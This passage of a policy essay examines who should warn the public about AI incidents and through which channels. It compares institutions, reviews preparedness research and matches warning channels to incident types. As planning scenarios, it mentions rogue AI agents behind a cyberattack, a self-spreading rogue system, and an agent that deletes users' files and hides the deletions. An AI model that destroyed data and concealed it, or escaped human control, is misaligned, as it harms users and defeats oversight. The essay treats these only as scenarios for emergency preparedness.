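| Company | Has the logs, but may know little about harm outside its product | Minutes, once someone decides | Can write to its users, but not use official alert networks | Its own users |
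| Regulator | Knows what companies report, and can compare them | Usually days | Can sometimes order a company to warn people | Small, unless journalists take up the story |
| Cyber agency | Can analyse an attack across many victims | Hours or days | Often limited to giving advice | Mostly security staff |
| Civil-protection authority | Knows how to warn people, but usually little about AI | Minutes for familiar hazards | Can send alerts to phones | Nearly everyone in an area |

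The company has the facts and the civil-protection authority can reach the most people, but neither is well placed to decide alone whether to issue a warning. The company may want to keep quiet, and the authority may not understand what it has heard. A cyber agency could act as an intermediary, checking the company's account and turning it into an instruction. That would add a step, so the three would need to agree in advance on names, phone numbers and a time limit. If the company hasn't warned its users by the deadline, the agency should be free to warn them publicly.

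In California, the office that receives AI incident reports also coordinates responses to wildfires and earthquakes. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a specialist nonprofit, is itself an alerting authority. Governments could give an AI incident body similar authority, though perhaps only for quieter channels than the emergency alerts that sound a siren on phones.

### What AI emergency planners have left out

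Researchers have begun to plan for AI emergencies, but they have mostly considered what governments and companies should tell one another. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) covers cases in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI system. It finds no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Its main recommendations cover detection, escalation and containment. They include reporting duties and whistleblower protections, but not public warnings.

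Exercises for officials have had a similar emphasis. In *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants played senior American security officials facing a huge cyberattack. About a week later in game time, they learned that rogue AI agents were behind it. They had badly wanted to know who was responsible, because they would have responded very differently to China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They also wanted secure communications, backup systems and a prewritten plan. Participants in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* wanted agreed thresholds and channels for coordinating the government's response. Chatham House recommends better channels between experts and policymakers.

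The public can't wait a week to find out who is responsible for an incident, and often doesn't need to know. If an attack has cut off the water supply, people need to know where to get clean water.

China has gone further in treating AI as a possible source of public emergencies. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The country's emergency system has four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and rebuilding. A Chinese standards committee has applied the same phases to generative AI, with four levels of severity.

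Zhang and colleagues use a phase called "early warning" mainly to discuss how developers could test their models for dangerous capabilities. They compare their proposals to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. That is reasonable for a paper about prevention, but it leaves open who would warn Chinese citizens and how.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to list what governments need. The team collected severe scenarios from published sources, involving loss of control, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks, then asked which government capabilities would help in each. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, and each at most twice, so they treat the results as illustrative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries helped in the widest range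 of scenarios. Cutting off AI systems already in use was needed less often, but was the capability most likely to change the outcome.

Their discussion doesn't cover public warning, although some of the capabilities would require it. If a government suddenly cut off a widely used AI system without telling hospitals, businesses and ordinary users what had stopped working and what to do instead, the containment could itself cause an emergency.

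The pilot's advice to choose in advance a lead institution for each kind of crisis would also help with warnings. An earlier paper, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), proposes a public registry where companies and agencies file their plans for given scenarios. They could also state in each plan who would warn the public, through which channel and how soon. Officials could then see whether several organisations planned to send the same warning or none did.

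### When an AI incident would justify a phone siren

Cell broadcast would make sense if an AI incident threatened lives in a particular area, people there could protect themselves, and slower channels would reach them too late. Suppose an AI agent gets into a water-treatment plant and changes the amount of chlorine. Residents would need to stop drinking tap water at once. The authorities would send the same alert if a person had made the change or a valve had failed, and they needn't mention AI.

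An alert about AI itself would be much harder to justify. Most of the incidents of 2026 either put data or money at risk or put nobody at risk. Britain reserves its alerts for life-threatening emergencies, and 88% of Dutch alerts in 2025 were about fires, according to Security Management's *Jaaroverzicht NL-Alert 2025*. The American government has never sent a national alert except as a test.

The other problem is that victims may be scattered. If Wren's 40,000 users lived in a country of 60 million people, a national alert would go to about 1,500 people for each user at risk. Many people who don't use Wren would spend time finding out what it was, and some might turn off their alerts and miss the next flood warning.

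Since 2025, American phone companies in the scheme have had to support alerts that arrive without the usual sound and vibration. Silent alerts would not solve the problem, because they would still go to everyone in the area and reach few people who could use them. The American rules may change. Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on the FCC's Proposed Modernization of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2026) shows that the FCC was consulting on them in August 2026.

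A national alert might be justified if a rogue system were spreading through household devices and people could stop it by unplugging them. Officials would need strong evidence that unplugging worked, and a backup channel such as radio in case the attack had also reached the phone network. If they had no useful instruction to give, they should hold a press conference instead.

### Matching the channel to the incident

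The best channel for each of the three kinds of incident depends on what the attacker controls and whether anyone has a list of the people at risk. The sender also needs some evidence that the warning worked. Delivery of an email is very weak evidence, so where possible the sender should count the protective actions people take and send reminders only to those who haven't acted. Nobody can count these actions directly for voice-cloning fraud, so a quick survey is probably the best substitute.

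| Incident | Issuer | First channel | Backup channel | Confirmation of receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model behaviour: an agent deletes users' files and hides the deletions | The provider | A notice that blocks the agent's next session until the user responds | Email, then a text to users who haven't responded | Users' responses, and the number of agents still running |
| Compromised system: an intruder controls an email assistant | The provider, or the cyber agency if the provider misses its deadline | Text message | The provider's website, the cyber agency's website and news media | The number of mailboxes still connected |
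| Emerging misuse: fraudsters clone relatives' voices | The police or a consumer agency, together with banks | Bank warnings before unusual payments, and local radio | Letters and community organisations | A short telephone survey, including people with only a landline |
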